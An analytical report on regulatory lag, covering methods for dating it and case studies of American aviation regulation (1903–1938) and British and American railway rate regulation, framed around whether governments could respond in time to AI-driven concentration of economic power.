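# How quickly governments have responded to sudden concentrations of economic power, and what that implies for AI

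## What a regulatory lag is and how to date one

Regulatory lag is the time between a new concentration of economic power and the state's response to it. Railway companies, Standard Oil and the large internet platforms each became powerful faster than governments moved to check or tax them. The length of the lag depends on the country, the kind of response and, to a surprising degree, how one measures it.

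People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in regulatory lag because they want to know whether governments would act in time if AI quickly concentrated wealth and capability. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) warns that, as AI comes to control robots and other machines, a few firms may own the computing power, models and hardware on which everyone else depends, and a slow state may notice only when the arrangement is entrenched. Judging whether governments would act in time requires estimates of both the lag and the warning window, which is the time between the first widely accepted sign of a new power and the point after which the state can no longer check it. Historical cases mostly help estimate the lag. Estimating the window requires another kind of evidence because it depends on how fast AI advances, which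 is the subject of the debate over "takeoff speeds".

Governments have three main instruments against private economic power. Regulation sets rules for what a firm may do or charge, usually enforced by an agency. Antitrust law forbids firms to monopolise a market or combine to restrict competition, and lets governments sue to block mergers or break up companies. Tax takes part of a firm's gains for public use but otherwise leaves the firm as it is. The three can reach the same industry years apart, so a statement like "the government took twenty years" is unclear unless we know which instrument it refers to.

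### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922), according to *Sociology and Scientism*. Ogburn divided a society's inheritance into material culture, such as machines, buildings and raw materials, and adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions by which people adjust to material culture. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first, and the two fit badly until adaptive culture catches up. He did not offer this as a universal law, and he allowed that a society with enough foresight could adapt in advance.

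Ogburn also tried to measure a lag, which few of his successors did. His main case was workmen's compensation in the United States, the system under which an injured worker receives a fixed payment without having to sue. He put the end of the lag at about 1915, since no general state compensation law was in force before 1910, five states had one by the start of 1912, and forty had one by 1920. The beginning was harder to date because nobody had counted early industrial accidents. He took a fatality rate of about one death a year per thousand men, calculated from 1913 figures, and applied it to the 3.5 million men who worked in manufacturing, transport and trade in 1870. That gave about 3,500 deaths that year, which he thought was enough to justify a compensation system. He concluded that the need arose between 1850 and 1870 and that the lag lasted about half a century.

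The weak point in Ogburn's estimate is the start date, because he had to judge when the law *ought* to have changed. A reader who accepted all his figures but dated the need to 1890 would shorten the lag to 25 years. His own survey of other countries also shows that Germany and Austria passed compensation acts in the 1880s, some thirty years before most American states, with much the same machines in their factories, so the length of a lag depends on a country and its institutions at least as much as on the technology.

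Lawyers later named this gap the "pacing problem", which Adam Thierer, writing at the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), describes as the notion that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. The legal scholar Gary Marchant had set out the fullest version in 2011. He argued that technology is accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down. In his account, legislatures take up an issue when a crisis forces them to and may not return to it for decades. American agencies must assemble an ever larger body of analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts follow precedent by design. As a result, obsolete rules still govern some activities, and others have no meaningful oversight.

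One of Marchant's examples is the Delaney Clause of 1958, in which Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to think that about half of all chemicals would do so at very high doses. Congress amended the law in 1996. The example is a good one, but Marchant's evidence that law is slow consists of cases like this and the opinions of experts, whereas he supports the acceleration of technology with numbers (transistor counts, the cost of DNA sequencing, patent filings). His material is not enough to work out how many years a government typically takes.

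The work of David Collingridge, a British historian of science who wrote in the 1980s, shows most clearly why a lag matters. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and it must still be possible to change the technology. These conditions tend not to hold at the same time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that an early technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only after firms have built it, sold it widely and worked it into the rest of the economy. By then so many people have arranged their affairs around it that changing it is expensive. Control therefore gets harder every year, but the ideal lag is still longer than zero, because lawmakers who act at once know too little. A legislator who drafted an aviation code in 1904, for example,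 would have known almost nothing about aviation. Some governments have waited on purpose for this reason.

### Lags and delays

A regulatory lag occurs when a new activity goes ahead and the rules for it arrive late. It differs from a delay, in which the activity cannot lawfully begin, or cannot grow, until somebody gives permission, and the permission arrives late. A new medicine usually faces a delay because its maker must wait for approval. A new social network can produce a lag because it can open to the public on the day its software works, before the legislature has written rules for it.

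Economists who study electricity and other utilities use "regulatory lag" for the time a regulated company waits before its prices catch up with its costs, which is closer to what this report calls a delay. The distinction matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. A licensing requirement, for example, shortens the lag because the state must review each product before its release, but the review delays the release. An industry can also suffer both at once, as American aviation did.

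### The dating procedure

Ogburn's difficulty disappears if one counts only between events that left a date in the record. Each historical case then has two possible start dates:

- **First commercial operation:** the year in which somebody first sold the new product or service on a regular basis.
- **First official complaint or inquiry:** the year in which a public body or officeholder first put the problem on record, for instance through a hearing, a commission or a request for new powers.

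It also has three possible end dates, and each gives its own measure of the lag:

- **Time to first law** runs to the first national statute, or its equivalent, aimed at the new power.
- **Time to binding power** runs to the state's first use of an enforceable power that changed what the firms could do.
- **Time to effect** runs until prices, market share or tax paid measurably changed because of the state's action.

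The last is the hardest to establish, because prices in a young industry often fall without state action, and showing that the state contributed takes some care.

Liu proposes a similar test for when a lag ends. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, or delivers funds or other support to the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The procedure here is stricter because it uses a formal review only to start a clock, since an inquiry can run for years while the firms carry on as before.

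The dates also divide the interval into three stages. Recognition runs from the first commercial operation to the first official complaint or inquiry. Decision runs from there to the first law. Enforcement runs from the law to the first use of a binding power, and then to its effect. If the first sale came in year 0, the first inquiry in year 10, the law in year 13 and the first enforced order in year 20, recognition took ten years, decision three and enforcement seven. Looking only at the time to first law can make the legislature look slow, even though ten of those 13 years passed before the first inquiry. The order can also vary, because officials sometimes use an old power against a new firm before a new law is passed.

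Some cases have no end date yet. If a state has gone fifteen years without using a binding power, the time to binding power is "more than fifteen years", and statisticians call the case censored. Leaving such cases out makes governments look faster than they are, because the responses that have not happened yet are the slow ones.

A lag measured in years also doesn't show how much the industry grew before the government acted. To account for that growth, one can divide the lag by the time the industry took to double in size, which gives the lag in doublings. Over an eight-year lag, an industry that doubles every four years goes through two doublings and reaches four times its original size, while one that doubles every year goes through eight and reaches 256 times.

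### A worked example: American aviation, 1903 to 1938

Commercial flight is a good practice case, partly because people already cite it as a precedent. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), for example, draws on it alongside biotechnology and the internet.

On 17 December 1903, Orville Wright flew 120 feet in North Carolina. The Air Commerce Act became law on 20 May 1926. According to *The Road to Regulation* (2002), it established the first federal agency with authority over the licensing, inspection and operation of aircraft. The lag between the two dates is 22 years and five months, or 23 years if we subtract only the calendar years.

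The arithmetic is right, but there was hardly an industry to regulate for most of that period. DRE (2022), a legal historian writing at the Legal History Blog, dates scheduled air mail in the United States to 1918 and transcontinental service to 1920, when bonfires guided the pilots at night. Air mail is an imperfect stand-in for a first commercial operation because it was a government postal service, but it did run regularly. The lag is eight years if counted from 1918.

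Counting from the first official complaint or inquiry gives an even shorter lag. The American Bar Association had a committee on the law of aeronautics from 1920, but the association is a private body. In 1922, four years before the Act, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, began to lobby for a federal bureau to regulate civilian flying. The lag for the same statute is therefore 23, eight or four years, depending on the start date.

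The Air Commerce Act of 1926 addressed safety by letting the Secretary of Commerce register and inspect aircraft, rate pilots, certify airports and issue safety rules. Control of the market, which matters more for a study of economic power, came through air mail contracts. From 1925 the Post Office used generous contracts to support the airlines, and in 1929 it paid them over $9 million more than it collected in postage on the mail they carried. In 1930 Congress gave the Postmaster General, Walter Brown, wide powers over those contracts. Brown wanted a few financially secure carriers, and four of them ended up with the transcontinental routes.

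Senator Hugo Black opened an investigation in the autumn of 1933. Early in 1934 a new Postmaster General, James Farley, cancelled every air mail contract and gave the mail to the Army. Twelve Army pilots died in less than a month. That June Congress put the Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated the railways, in charge of setting air mail rates. Nobody regulated passenger fares until the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which created a single agency, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board, to regulate both fares and routes.

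The table gives the years from each starting point to each law.

| Counting from | Safety rules (1926) | Air mail rates (1934) | Fares and routes (1938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | 23 | 31 | 35 |
| Scheduled air mail, 1918 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Hoover's campaign for a bureau, 1922 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Black's Senate investigation, 1933 | – | 1 | 5 |

The lag in regulating American aviation can therefore reasonably be put at anywhere between one year and 35. The individual stages are more informative than the totals. On safety, the state took four years to recognise a problem and four to decide. On the airlines' commercial power, it took fifteen years to open an inquiry but less than one more to pass a law, because the inquiry had become a front-page scandal. Farley's cancellation came before that law, so the state used a binding power before it had a statute designed for the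 purpose. The pilots' deaths show that a fast response is not necessarily a good one.

If the effect means lower fares or a smaller share for the biggest airlines, it cannot be dated. The 1938 Act automatically gave eighteen carriers permanent certificates for the routes they already flew, and DRE finds that the Board generally protected their markets. The large carriers had wanted such a regulator for years. Although the legislation was complete in 1938, the response was still unfinished as a check on the leading firms a decade later.

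In the years after the First World War, American law was late in giving aviators permission to fly as well as in restraining them. Under an old maxim of property law, whoever owns the soil owns everything above it up to the heavens, so on a strict reading a flight trespassed on every property it crossed. In 1922 the Bar Association approved a model statute that permitted flight over other people's land unless the aircraft flew low enough to interfere with the land's use. In 1923 a Minnesota judge reached the same result without a statute.

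### Common errors

Counting a regulatory lag from the date of an invention can inflate it. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) notes that carriages on wooden track were hauling coal near Newcastle in 1676. A railway lag counted from that date would include a century and a half in which no railway company had enough power to need regulating. The date of an invention can help show how much warning a government could have had, but the time from invention to regulation isn't a response time.

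The opposite mistake is to end the lag at a law that nobody could enforce, which makes the government's response look faster than it was. Maryland passed a limited compensation law for injured workers in 1902, Montana passed one in 1909, and New York passed a general one in 1910, but the courts struck down all three. Treating Maryland's 1902 law as the end of the lag would wrongly shorten Ogburn's figure by some years.

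A legal power can also survive in court but go unused. Some aviation lawyers argued that the 1926 Act already allowed Hoover to limit the number of carriers on a route and fix their fares, but his head of aeronautics, William MacCracken, could never persuade him to try. The US National Institutes of Health holds "march-in rights" over patents on research it has paid for. Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues pointed out in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that the agency had never exercised these rights, even where high prices kept patients from treatment. This is why time to first law and time to binding power need separate columns.

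A long time to first law can simply mean that no one needed a new law because older rules already applied. Those rules are easy to overlook, since nobody announces that they still apply. Bennett Moses retells a joke by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case over a butter churn because he had found no law about churns. The belief that AI operates in a legal void is a modern version of the same mistake. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) observe in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* that one or more federal agencies already regulate virtually every American sector in which firms might use AI.

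Whether the older law worked is a separate question, which depends on its results. American workers in 1900 could sue a negligent employer under centuries-old common law. But the employer could usually defeat the claim by arguing that the worker had accepted the risks of the job or been careless, or that a fellow worker was to blame. In New York in the first decade of the century, liability insurers said they paid for one in eight reported injuries. Ogburn was justified in counting those years as part of the lag because the law mostly failed, though he would not have been if courts had regularly made employers pay.

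### Objections to the idea of a lag

Some scholars think it is wrong to say that law lags behind technology. The best known is Jasanoff, who works in science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society shape each other, and who calls this idea the "law-lag narrative". In *Law, Science, and Technology*, a summary of her own research, she argues that law shapes the conditions for discovery and development from the start, for example through intellectual property and liability rules. The University of Oxford abstract for the 2025–26 Clarendon Law Lectures goes further, stating that the belief that facts and artifacts come first and norms afterwards "profoundly misrepresents" how science, technology and law are related.

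Others have applied this argument to new technologies. In The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm dispute the common image of governments chasing a runaway technology. They argue that governments helped create the AI boom through public research money, tax breaks and a run of national AI strategies from 2017 on. Their deeper, political objection is that if people assume technology always arrives first, nobody has to defend the decision to promote it, and the public never debates whether it wants the technology. Anh Nguyen of the University of Amsterdam, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2026), similarly argues that patents, export controls and public procurement are already settling who will control quantum technologies, before there is a market to regulate. Nguyen thinks the complaint that law comes too early or too late is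 not necessarily wrong, but is far from complete.

The aviation record supports these critics on the facts. The federal government had funded the industry and chosen the four transcontinental airlines that came to dominate it. But there was still a lag, because the subsidies began in 1925 and no statute gave an independent commission authority over air mail rates until 1934. A state can help create a concentration of power and still take years to check it, and officials may be slower to see problems in something they built. Jasanoff herself seems to accept that such delays occur. According to Times Higher Education's review of her book *The Ethics of Invention*, she argues that legal protections usually lag behind the introduction of new technology.

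Bennett Moses, a law professor in Sydney, has a more technical objection, and for anyone trying to measure a lag it is the more troublesome one. Talk of a race between law and technology treats each of them as a thing that has reached some measurable stage of progress, and she sees no reason to think that either is. What actually happens, in her account, is that a technology makes new conduct possible and one of four problems follows:

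1. People may need a special law to ban, limit or encourage the new conduct.
2. Nobody may know how an existing rule applies. Illinois judges once treated a railway line as a public highway and in a later case took the contrary view, and the railway company won both times.
3. An existing rule may catch too much or too little. American disability law protects workers who have an impairment, but may not protect those whose genes merely make a future illness likely.
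4. A rule may have lost the premise that justified it, as the maxim about owning the heavens did once people could fly.

These four problems take different amounts of time to resolve. A court can clear up an uncertainty with one ruling, whereas a special law needs a legislature. Ogburn and Marchant treat all four as a single gap, but an average across them would not measure how long any one of them lasts. In aviation, the 1923 Minnesota judgment and the 1926 Act answered different problems, so there was no single lag for either to end.

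Her objection is much weaker against a measure limited to one kind of problem. One item on her list is the need for a special law, or a new use of an old one, against firms that have gained great economic power. For that problem, we can count the years between two recorded events in one country's use of one instrument. Counting them does not require assuming that law as a whole lags behind technology as a whole, or that an earlier response would have been better.

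Because of Jasanoff's objection, the record accompanying each lag must also include what the state had already done to create the power it later tried to check. Liu adds the question of how much the response covers. A government may respond promptly to the deployments it can see while most go unreported, and its lag will then look short. The 1934 Act, for example, came within a year of Black's investigation but did not regulate passenger fares.

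## Railroads in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States both opened steam railways to regular traffic around 1830, so comparing them shows how two governments dealt with the same technology. Parliament passed a general railway law in 1840, and Congress passed one 47 years later, in 1887. The gap was smaller for control over freight charges, which the British government gained about 13 years before the US government did.

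### Britain from the first line to the 1844 Act

The usual start date for British railways is 1830, when the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. The Stockton and Darlington Railway had been running since 1825, but its steam engine mainly pulled coal, while horses drew the passenger coaches of several competing firms. *The development of the railway network in Britain 1825-1911* (Shaw-Taylor and You) describes the Liverpool and Manchester as the first public railway to haul both passengers and freight by steam.

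Parliament helped create the railway companies' power that it later tried to check. Each company needed its own Act, which let it build its line through private estates and across public roads. According to *Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003), MPs expected a railway to work much like a toll road, with rival carriers paying to use the track and competing for customers. The Acts therefore capped the toll for using the track but not the price of carrying passengers or goods. Unlike the Acts for toll roads, they also set no end date for the companies' rights.

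On 17 May 1836, when Britain had 403 miles of railway, the MP James Morrison told the Commons that competition would not keep railway prices down. He argued that the first company between two towns takes the best route, so a later one starts at a disadvantage. If a rival threatens to build, the first company can cut its charges until the rival gives up and then raise them again. Morrison wanted every new railway Act to let Parliament revise the company's charges from time to time. He thought a cap on dividends would fail because a company could pass profits to its shareholders under other names. He would have preferred a board of railway commissioners, but did not propose one because the new Poor Law Commissioners had just caused an uproar. Parliament adopted none of his ideas.

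In 1839 traders petitioned the Commons about the London and Birmingham Railway, and a select committee of MPs found that competition between carriers on the same track had failed. A rival carrier could lawfully run an engine on the line, but had no practical way to get water for it or use the company's stations. The committee also thought that safety required a single management on each line. It concluded that the monopoly was unavoidable and that the state therefore had to control it.

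The Railway Regulation Act followed in August 1840. It led to a railway department at the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, with a staff of three: a statistician, an engineer and a lawyer. The department could inspect new lines and investigate accidents. The original bill would also have opened the companies' accounts to the government. After heavy criticism in Parliament, where some members were railway directors, the companies had to report only total traffic and accidents.

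Bailey writes that the Act also let the Board supervise fares, though its early casework suggests it could do little more than ask questions. In 1842 a commuter named Langford complained that he paid two shillings for a journey to London, fourpence more than separate tickets for the two halves. The company defended the fare but agreed to bring its prices into line. When an MP objected that the Great Western Railway had given one coach firm a monopoly on the connection to Oxford, the Board had no power to act.

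William Gladstone, who became President of the Board of Trade in 1843, had noticed that rates rose after companies merged. In 1844 a select committee recommended that the government be able to revise a new line's charges, or buy the line, after fifteen years. Gladstone's cabinet colleagues were indifferent or hostile. The prime minister, Robert Peel, said that shareholders had invested trusting Parliament's earlier Acts, and that the threat of competition was the natural control. Gladstone defended his bill for over two hours on 8 July, but the Act that passed in August was much weaker.

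The *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, allowed the Treasury to revise a railway's charges only if its profits exceeded 10 per cent, and the Treasury then had to guarantee the company that 10 per cent. The power covered only lines that Parliament authorised from 1844 on, and each line was exempt for 21 years, so the Treasury could not use it before 1866. After the same interval, the Treasury could buy a line for 25 years' worth of profits, or £1 million for a line making £40,000 a year in profit. The Act also barred the Treasury from giving notice of either step until Parliament had provided the funds.

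The Act did require any railway that earned at least a third of its revenue from passengers to run a train each weekday that stopped at every station, averaged at least 12 miles an hour and carried third-class passengers under a roof for no more than a penny a mile. The state had therefore capped one fare within 14 years of the Liverpool and Manchester's opening, though it still did not control freight charges.

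### Why the 1844 powers went unused

No government ever revised a railway's charges or bought a line under the 1844 Act. In 1865 Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, privately told a colleague that the companies were "becoming powers in the state" and that he favoured buying them and leasing the lines out for short periods. He persuaded the prime minister to appoint a Royal Commission, which reported in 1867 that the Act's purchase powers were unworkable.

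The commission gave two main reasons. Many stretches of line predated the Act and were exempt. The companies had also kept incomplete accounts on different bases, so nobody could tell which of them earned more than 10 per cent. Morrison had warned in 1836 that the public could not trace a railway's profits, and in 1846 he pointed out that the Act contained no means of measuring them.

Probably no company qualified anyway. In 1844 the principal lines paid dividends of 8 or 10 per cent, but by 1865 the average return was about 4 per cent. An article in Dickens Journals Online, written some twenty years after the Act, also states that railway property had lost so much value that no line met the test. By 1867 the network had reached about 14,200 miles. William Galt, who had argued for nationalisation in the 1840s, told the commission that compulsory purchase of railways worth four or five hundred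 million pounds was out of the question.

Bailey thinks Gladstone's scheme might have worked if Parliament had passed it twenty years earlier, before anyone had laid track. By 1844, in his view, the railway lobby and the belief in property rights were too strong. But most of the network did not yet exist in 1844. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's series *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain* shows that Parliament authorised 7,356 miles in 1845 and 1846 alone, more than three times the length then open. MPs traded votes on railway bills during this boom, according to VoxEU's *Private benefits, public vices*. The Act applied to the new lines and still achieved nothing on rates, so its timing can't fully explain the failure. The 10 per cent threshold and the lack of usable accounts would have been problems at any date.

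A select committee advised in 1852–53 that Parliament should discourage railway mergers, but from 1850 to 1875 the Great Western and the London and North Western together absorbed 52 other companies.

### British control of freight rates, 1873 to 1894

An Act of 1854 forbade railways from giving any customer an undue preference. Parliament created a Railway Commission in 1873 and replaced it in 1888 with a Railway and Canal Commission, as The National Archives' *Railway and Canal Commission* records. The more important change in 1888 gave the Board of Trade authority to draw up a schedule of maximum charges for each company, which Parliament then confirmed.

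The order in the *Midland Railway (Rates and Charges) Order Confirmation Act 1891*, available on vLex, set the Midland's maximum rates for goods, including the station charges that traders and companies had disputed since the 1860s. It was due to take effect in August 1892 or on a later date chosen by the Board. Another order, also on vLex, was due to take effect on 1 January 1893 for a group of smaller companies.

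Some companies promptly raised their prices, since a legal maximum does not stop a company from raising a charge that is below it. The President of the Board of Trade acknowledged that some were charging 5 per cent more than in 1892, according to the 29 June 1893 report in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. Traders were angry because the campaign behind the 1888 Act had sought lower rates, not just revised ones, as one MP recalled in Hansard's debate on railway and canal rates and charges.

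Parliament responded in 1894 with an Act that let traders challenge an increase in freight charges and required the railway company to prove it reasonable. Hansard reports that traders had filed about 1,800 complaints by March 1895, many on behalf of several traders at once. Freight charges now had an enforceable ceiling and companies had to justify increases, nearly sixty years after Morrison asked Parliament to keep the power to revise charges.

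### The American states act first

*Congress and Railroad Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1994) reports that the American railroad network grew from about 40 miles in 1830 to 18,400 in 1855, and that the "railroad problem" was already a public issue by then. From 1858 to 1861, campaigners in the mid-Atlantic states wanted railroads to charge in proportion to distance. The state senates of Ohio and Pennsylvania held investigations in 1866 and 1867, the earliest official inquiries the paper lists.

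Much of the anger was about the price of short hauls. Several railroads might compete for freight between Chicago and New York while only one served a town along the way. That railroad could charge the town's farmers more for a short haul than it charged others for a longer haul over the same track. Railroads could also give secret refunds, called rebates, to large customers, most notoriously Standard Oil.

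Congress did not vote on railroad rates until 1874. States chartered the railroads, and most politicians believed that Congress could not regulate them without violating states' rights. The belief was so strong that Congress did not act even against railroads that obstructed the Union army in the Civil War. The Baltimore and Ohio refused to connect with other lines in Baltimore, so in April 1861 a Massachusetts regiment on its way to defend Washington had to march through the city to change trains. A crowd confronted the soldiers, and four of them died. The Republican Party, which controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency for much of the next decade, also had close ties to the railroads. Congress had given western railroads large grants of public land.

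The states acted sooner than Congress. In the early 1870s, legislatures in the Midwest passed the "Granger laws", named after the Grange, a farmers' organisation. Iowa's 1874 law set railroad rates directly, while other states used commissions. In March 1877, the Supreme Court held in *Munn v. Illinois*, a case about grain elevators, that a state could regulate private property devoted to a public use, and it upheld railroad laws on the same principle.

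State regulation still had limits. Investors could take their money to a state with less strict laws, and the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* calls the state commissions ineffective, incompetent and even corrupt. In the *Wabash* case of October 1886, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on short-haul charges because only Congress could regulate commerce between states. Most long-distance freight crossed a state line, so the Granger laws no longer applied to much of what they had covered.

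### Thirteen years in Congress

On 25 March 1874 the House of Representatives voted 121 to 115 to pass a bill by George McCrary, an Iowa Republican, to create a federal board that would set maximum freight rates. Republicans from the Midwest, the West and the border states backed it 63 to 6, while Democrats opposed it 69 to 5. Republicans held the Senate 54 to 19 but never brought the bill to the floor. Poole and Rosenthal suspect that the party was letting its farm-state members take a popular position without consequences.

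The next attempts came from Democrats. James Hopkins of Pittsburgh introduced a bill on behalf of independent oil refiners under pressure from Standard Oil. John Reagan of Texas took it over in 1878. Reagan had doubted that Congress had the authority to regulate railroads, but the reasoning in *Munn* changed his mind. His bill banned rebates and other discrimination and left enforcement to the courts. The House passed it in December 1878 by 139 to 104, with both parties badly split.

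Poole and Rosenthal studied every significant vote on railroad regulation from 1874 to 1887 to find out how a stable majority formed. They placed each member of Congress on a two-dimensional map based on his votes over his whole career. The main dimension separated the parties, with southern Democrats at one end. The second roughly separated farm districts from cities. For each vote, they drew the line across the map that best divided the yeas from the nays and counted the members who fell on the wrong side.

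They then compared those errors with the errors from guessing that everyone had voted with the majority:

proportional reduction in error = (minority votes − errors on the map) ÷ minority votes

A score of 1 means that the map places every member correctly, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing that every member voted with the majority. The 1878 vote on Reagan's bill scored 0.19, or about 84 errors for a minority of 104. In July 1886 the House chose Reagan's bill over a milder Senate bill by 134 to 104, and that vote scored 0.78, or about 23 errors. Members' votes on railroads were almost unrelated to their usual alliances in 1878, but by 1886 members mostly voted with their usual allies.

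Southern members had also changed sides. In 1874 southern Democrats voted 31 to 1 against McCrary's bill. Choosing between the two bills in 1886, members from the former Confederacy backed Reagan's 57 to 4. *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal 1993) uses this vote to argue that no strong law could have passed without the South.

That coalition survived a serious attempt to break it. In December 1884 James O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, moved to ban racial discrimination on trains, and the House agreed. O'Hara may well have been sincere, but many Republicans saw a chance to make southerners vote against the whole bill. Reagan adjourned the House that day. Two days after the first vote on the ban, his side won an amendment allowing "separate but equal" facilities by 132 to 124. The bill passed in January 1885 with segregation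 allowed.

The roll calls also show that both chambers caused the delay. The Senate was a veto point, a body whose refusal can stop a policy. It never voted on the bills that the House passed in 1874 and 1878, and it held no recorded vote on the subject until May 1884. But the House also held up the legislation between 1878 and 1885. It refused to take up Reagan's bill in February 1881. In 1882 a Republican-controlled committee would not release the bill, and a motion to force it out failed because the vote, 121 to 78 in favor, fell short of the required two-thirds. In April 1884 the House voted 120 to 102 against considering the bill. The House passed it in January 1885, but in February the Senate passed a different bill, by the Illinois Republican Shelby Cullom, that relied on a commission and had only a weak rule on short hauls. That Congress ended without reconciling the two.

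Scholars disagree about how much *Wabash* sped up federal railroad regulation. The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that the two chambers would have stayed deadlocked without it. The decision left a gap that only Congress could fill. But before the ruling, the Senate had already passed a new Cullom bill by 47 to 4 in May 1886, and the House had passed Reagan's by 192 to 41 in July. Poole and Rosenthal conclude from the debates that some law was coming anyway, though they concede that the votes cannot settle the matter because Congress never voted on the same choice before and after the decision. *Wabash* probably brought the law forward by a year or two at most.

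Reagan and Cullom then compromised on a bill that gave Reagan a ban on pools and Cullom his commission. In a pool, competing railroads shared traffic or revenue so that none had a reason to cut prices. The bill also prohibited charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one, but let the commission grant exceptions. It passed the House by 219 to 41, and President Cleveland signed it on 4 February 1887.

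### A commission without power over rates

The Interstate Commerce Act required all charges to be "reasonable and just", banned rebates and undue preferences, and made railroads publish their rates. It created a five-member Interstate Commerce Commission to investigate complaints. But it did not make clear who would set a new rate if the commission found the old one unreasonable.

The Interstate Commerce Commission believed it could set future railroad rates. Federal courts disagreed, and in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the commission that power. The commission also could not suspend a rate while investigating it. A railroad that disliked an order could ignore it and wait for a lawsuit, which the railroad would probably win. According to the magazine Regulation (2015), Hugo Meyer, an economist at the University of Chicago, counted 35 rate disputes that had reached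 the federal courts by 1905, of which the railroads had won 32.

Meyer thought the courts were right. He drew on the economists Arthur Hadley and Frank Taussig, who had pointed out that most of a railroad's costs stay the same however much traffic it carries. A railroad can cover those costs by charging more to customers willing to pay and less to those who would otherwise not ship, so unequal rates do not by themselves prove monopoly profit. His opponents replied that competition had failed in every country to protect railroad customers. Meyer was partisan, but his count supports the view, shared by both sides, that the commission had little control over rates.

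President Theodore Roosevelt made strengthening the commission a priority, and in June 1906 an almost unanimous Congress passed the Hepburn Act. The act gave the commission, which Congress had created 19 years earlier, the power to declare a rate unreasonable and set a new one. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer later based a general theory on this period's shift from courts to regulators.

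The 1887 Act had some force before then. The National Archives considers the ban on special rates and the duty to file annual reports the Act's most successful parts, though it adds that deciding which rates were discriminatory was difficult. The reports gave the American government a regular account of the companies' business, which the British government had lacked in 1867.

### Did the railroads want regulation?

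The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad managers were among the chief supporters of federal control. Price wars were ruining the railroads, and their pools kept collapsing because members cheated and no court would enforce the agreements. State laws were hostile and varied from place to place. A federal regulator could steady prices and shield the companies from the states.

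If Kolko is right, 1887 should not count as the end of the government's delay in responding, because the state was helping the railroads rather than checking them. Similarly, the large airlines had wanted the regulator that Congress gave them in 1938.

The strongest evidence against Kolko's account is the ban on pools. James (1992), in *A Party System Perspective on the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, points out that even the Senate's bill, supposedly the railroads' own, did not legalize pooling, which they wanted most, and the final Act made pools a crime. The voting also fits his account poorly, since the Act's most reliable supporters were southern Democrats and its core opponents came from New England and the big eastern cities.

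Kolko has a better case on the form that regulation took. James found that railroad representatives who testified to the Senate committee in New York generally favoured a commission and a flexible short-haul rule, and the Act contained both. But merchants' organisations also favoured both. In *Escaping the Periphery*, Maggor instead interprets rate controls as an industrial policy that western interests used to build up manufacturing on the frontier. It seems that the railroads helped make the 1887 Act mild but did not bring it about. The year 1887 is a reasonable date for the first law, but not for when the government gained control of rates.

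### Mileage, dates and lags

The table gives the length of railway open at the end of each year.

| Year | Event | Miles open |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | | |
| 1830 | Liverpool and Manchester line opens | 98 |
| 1836 | Morrison's speech | 403 |
| 1839 | Traders' petition and select committee | 970 |
| 1840 | First Railway Regulation Act | 1,498 |
| 1844 | Gladstone's Act | 2,148 |
| 1892 | Last year before the new maximum rates | about 20,000 |
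| **United States** | | |
| 1830 | First regular services | 40 |
| 1855 | Railroads already a public issue | 18,400 |
| 1866 | Ohio senate investigation | 36,800 |
| 1874 | McCrary bill | 72,200 |
| 1877 | *Munn* | 78,900 |
| 1886 | *Wabash*; Interstate Commerce Act follows in February | 136,200 |
| 1906 | Hepburn Act | 222,600 |

The British figures to 1844 come from The Peel Web's *Railway expansion*. The 1892 figure is an estimate that includes Ireland, since FRED's *Increases in Length of Railway Line Opened for Traffic for Great Britain* lacks three years around 1870. The American figures are the Census Bureau's count for 1830 plus the yearly increases in FRED's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*. Cain's narrower series in *Road mileage operated by railroads* is about 8 per cent lower for 1886.

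Between the first official complaint and the first law, the British rail network grew to 3.7 times its size in four years. The American network grew by the same factor, but over 21 years. Measured by network growth, both lags were therefore 1.9 doublings. The match is partly luck, because it depends on which complaint one counts from. If one counts from the McCrary bill of 1874, the American lag is only 0.9 doublings. If one counts to control of freight rates, the British lag is the longer one, at 5.6 doublings compared with 2.6 in the United States.

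Each pair of numbers in the next table gives the years since the first commercial operation, then the years since the first official complaint or inquiry. An asterisk marks a disputed entry.

| Country | First commercial operation | First official complaint or inquiry | Time to first law | Time to binding power (freight rates) | Time to effect (freight rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1830 | 1836* | 1840*: 10 / 4 | 1893*: 63 / 57 | 1894 or later*: at least 64 / 58 |
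| United States | 1830 | 1866* | 1887*: 57 / 21 | 1906*: 76 / 40 | 1906 or later*: at least 76 / 40 |

For Britain, a stricter count could start from the 1839 committee, since Morrison spoke only for himself. The second number in each pair would then be three years lower. The 1840 Act mostly concerned safety, so the first law against monopoly was arguably Gladstone's, at 14 and 8 years. If a cap on one class of passenger fare counts as binding power, his penny-a-mile trains would reduce the time to binding power to 14 and 8 years too. The date of effect is uncertain because the first new maximum rates led some companies to raise their prices.

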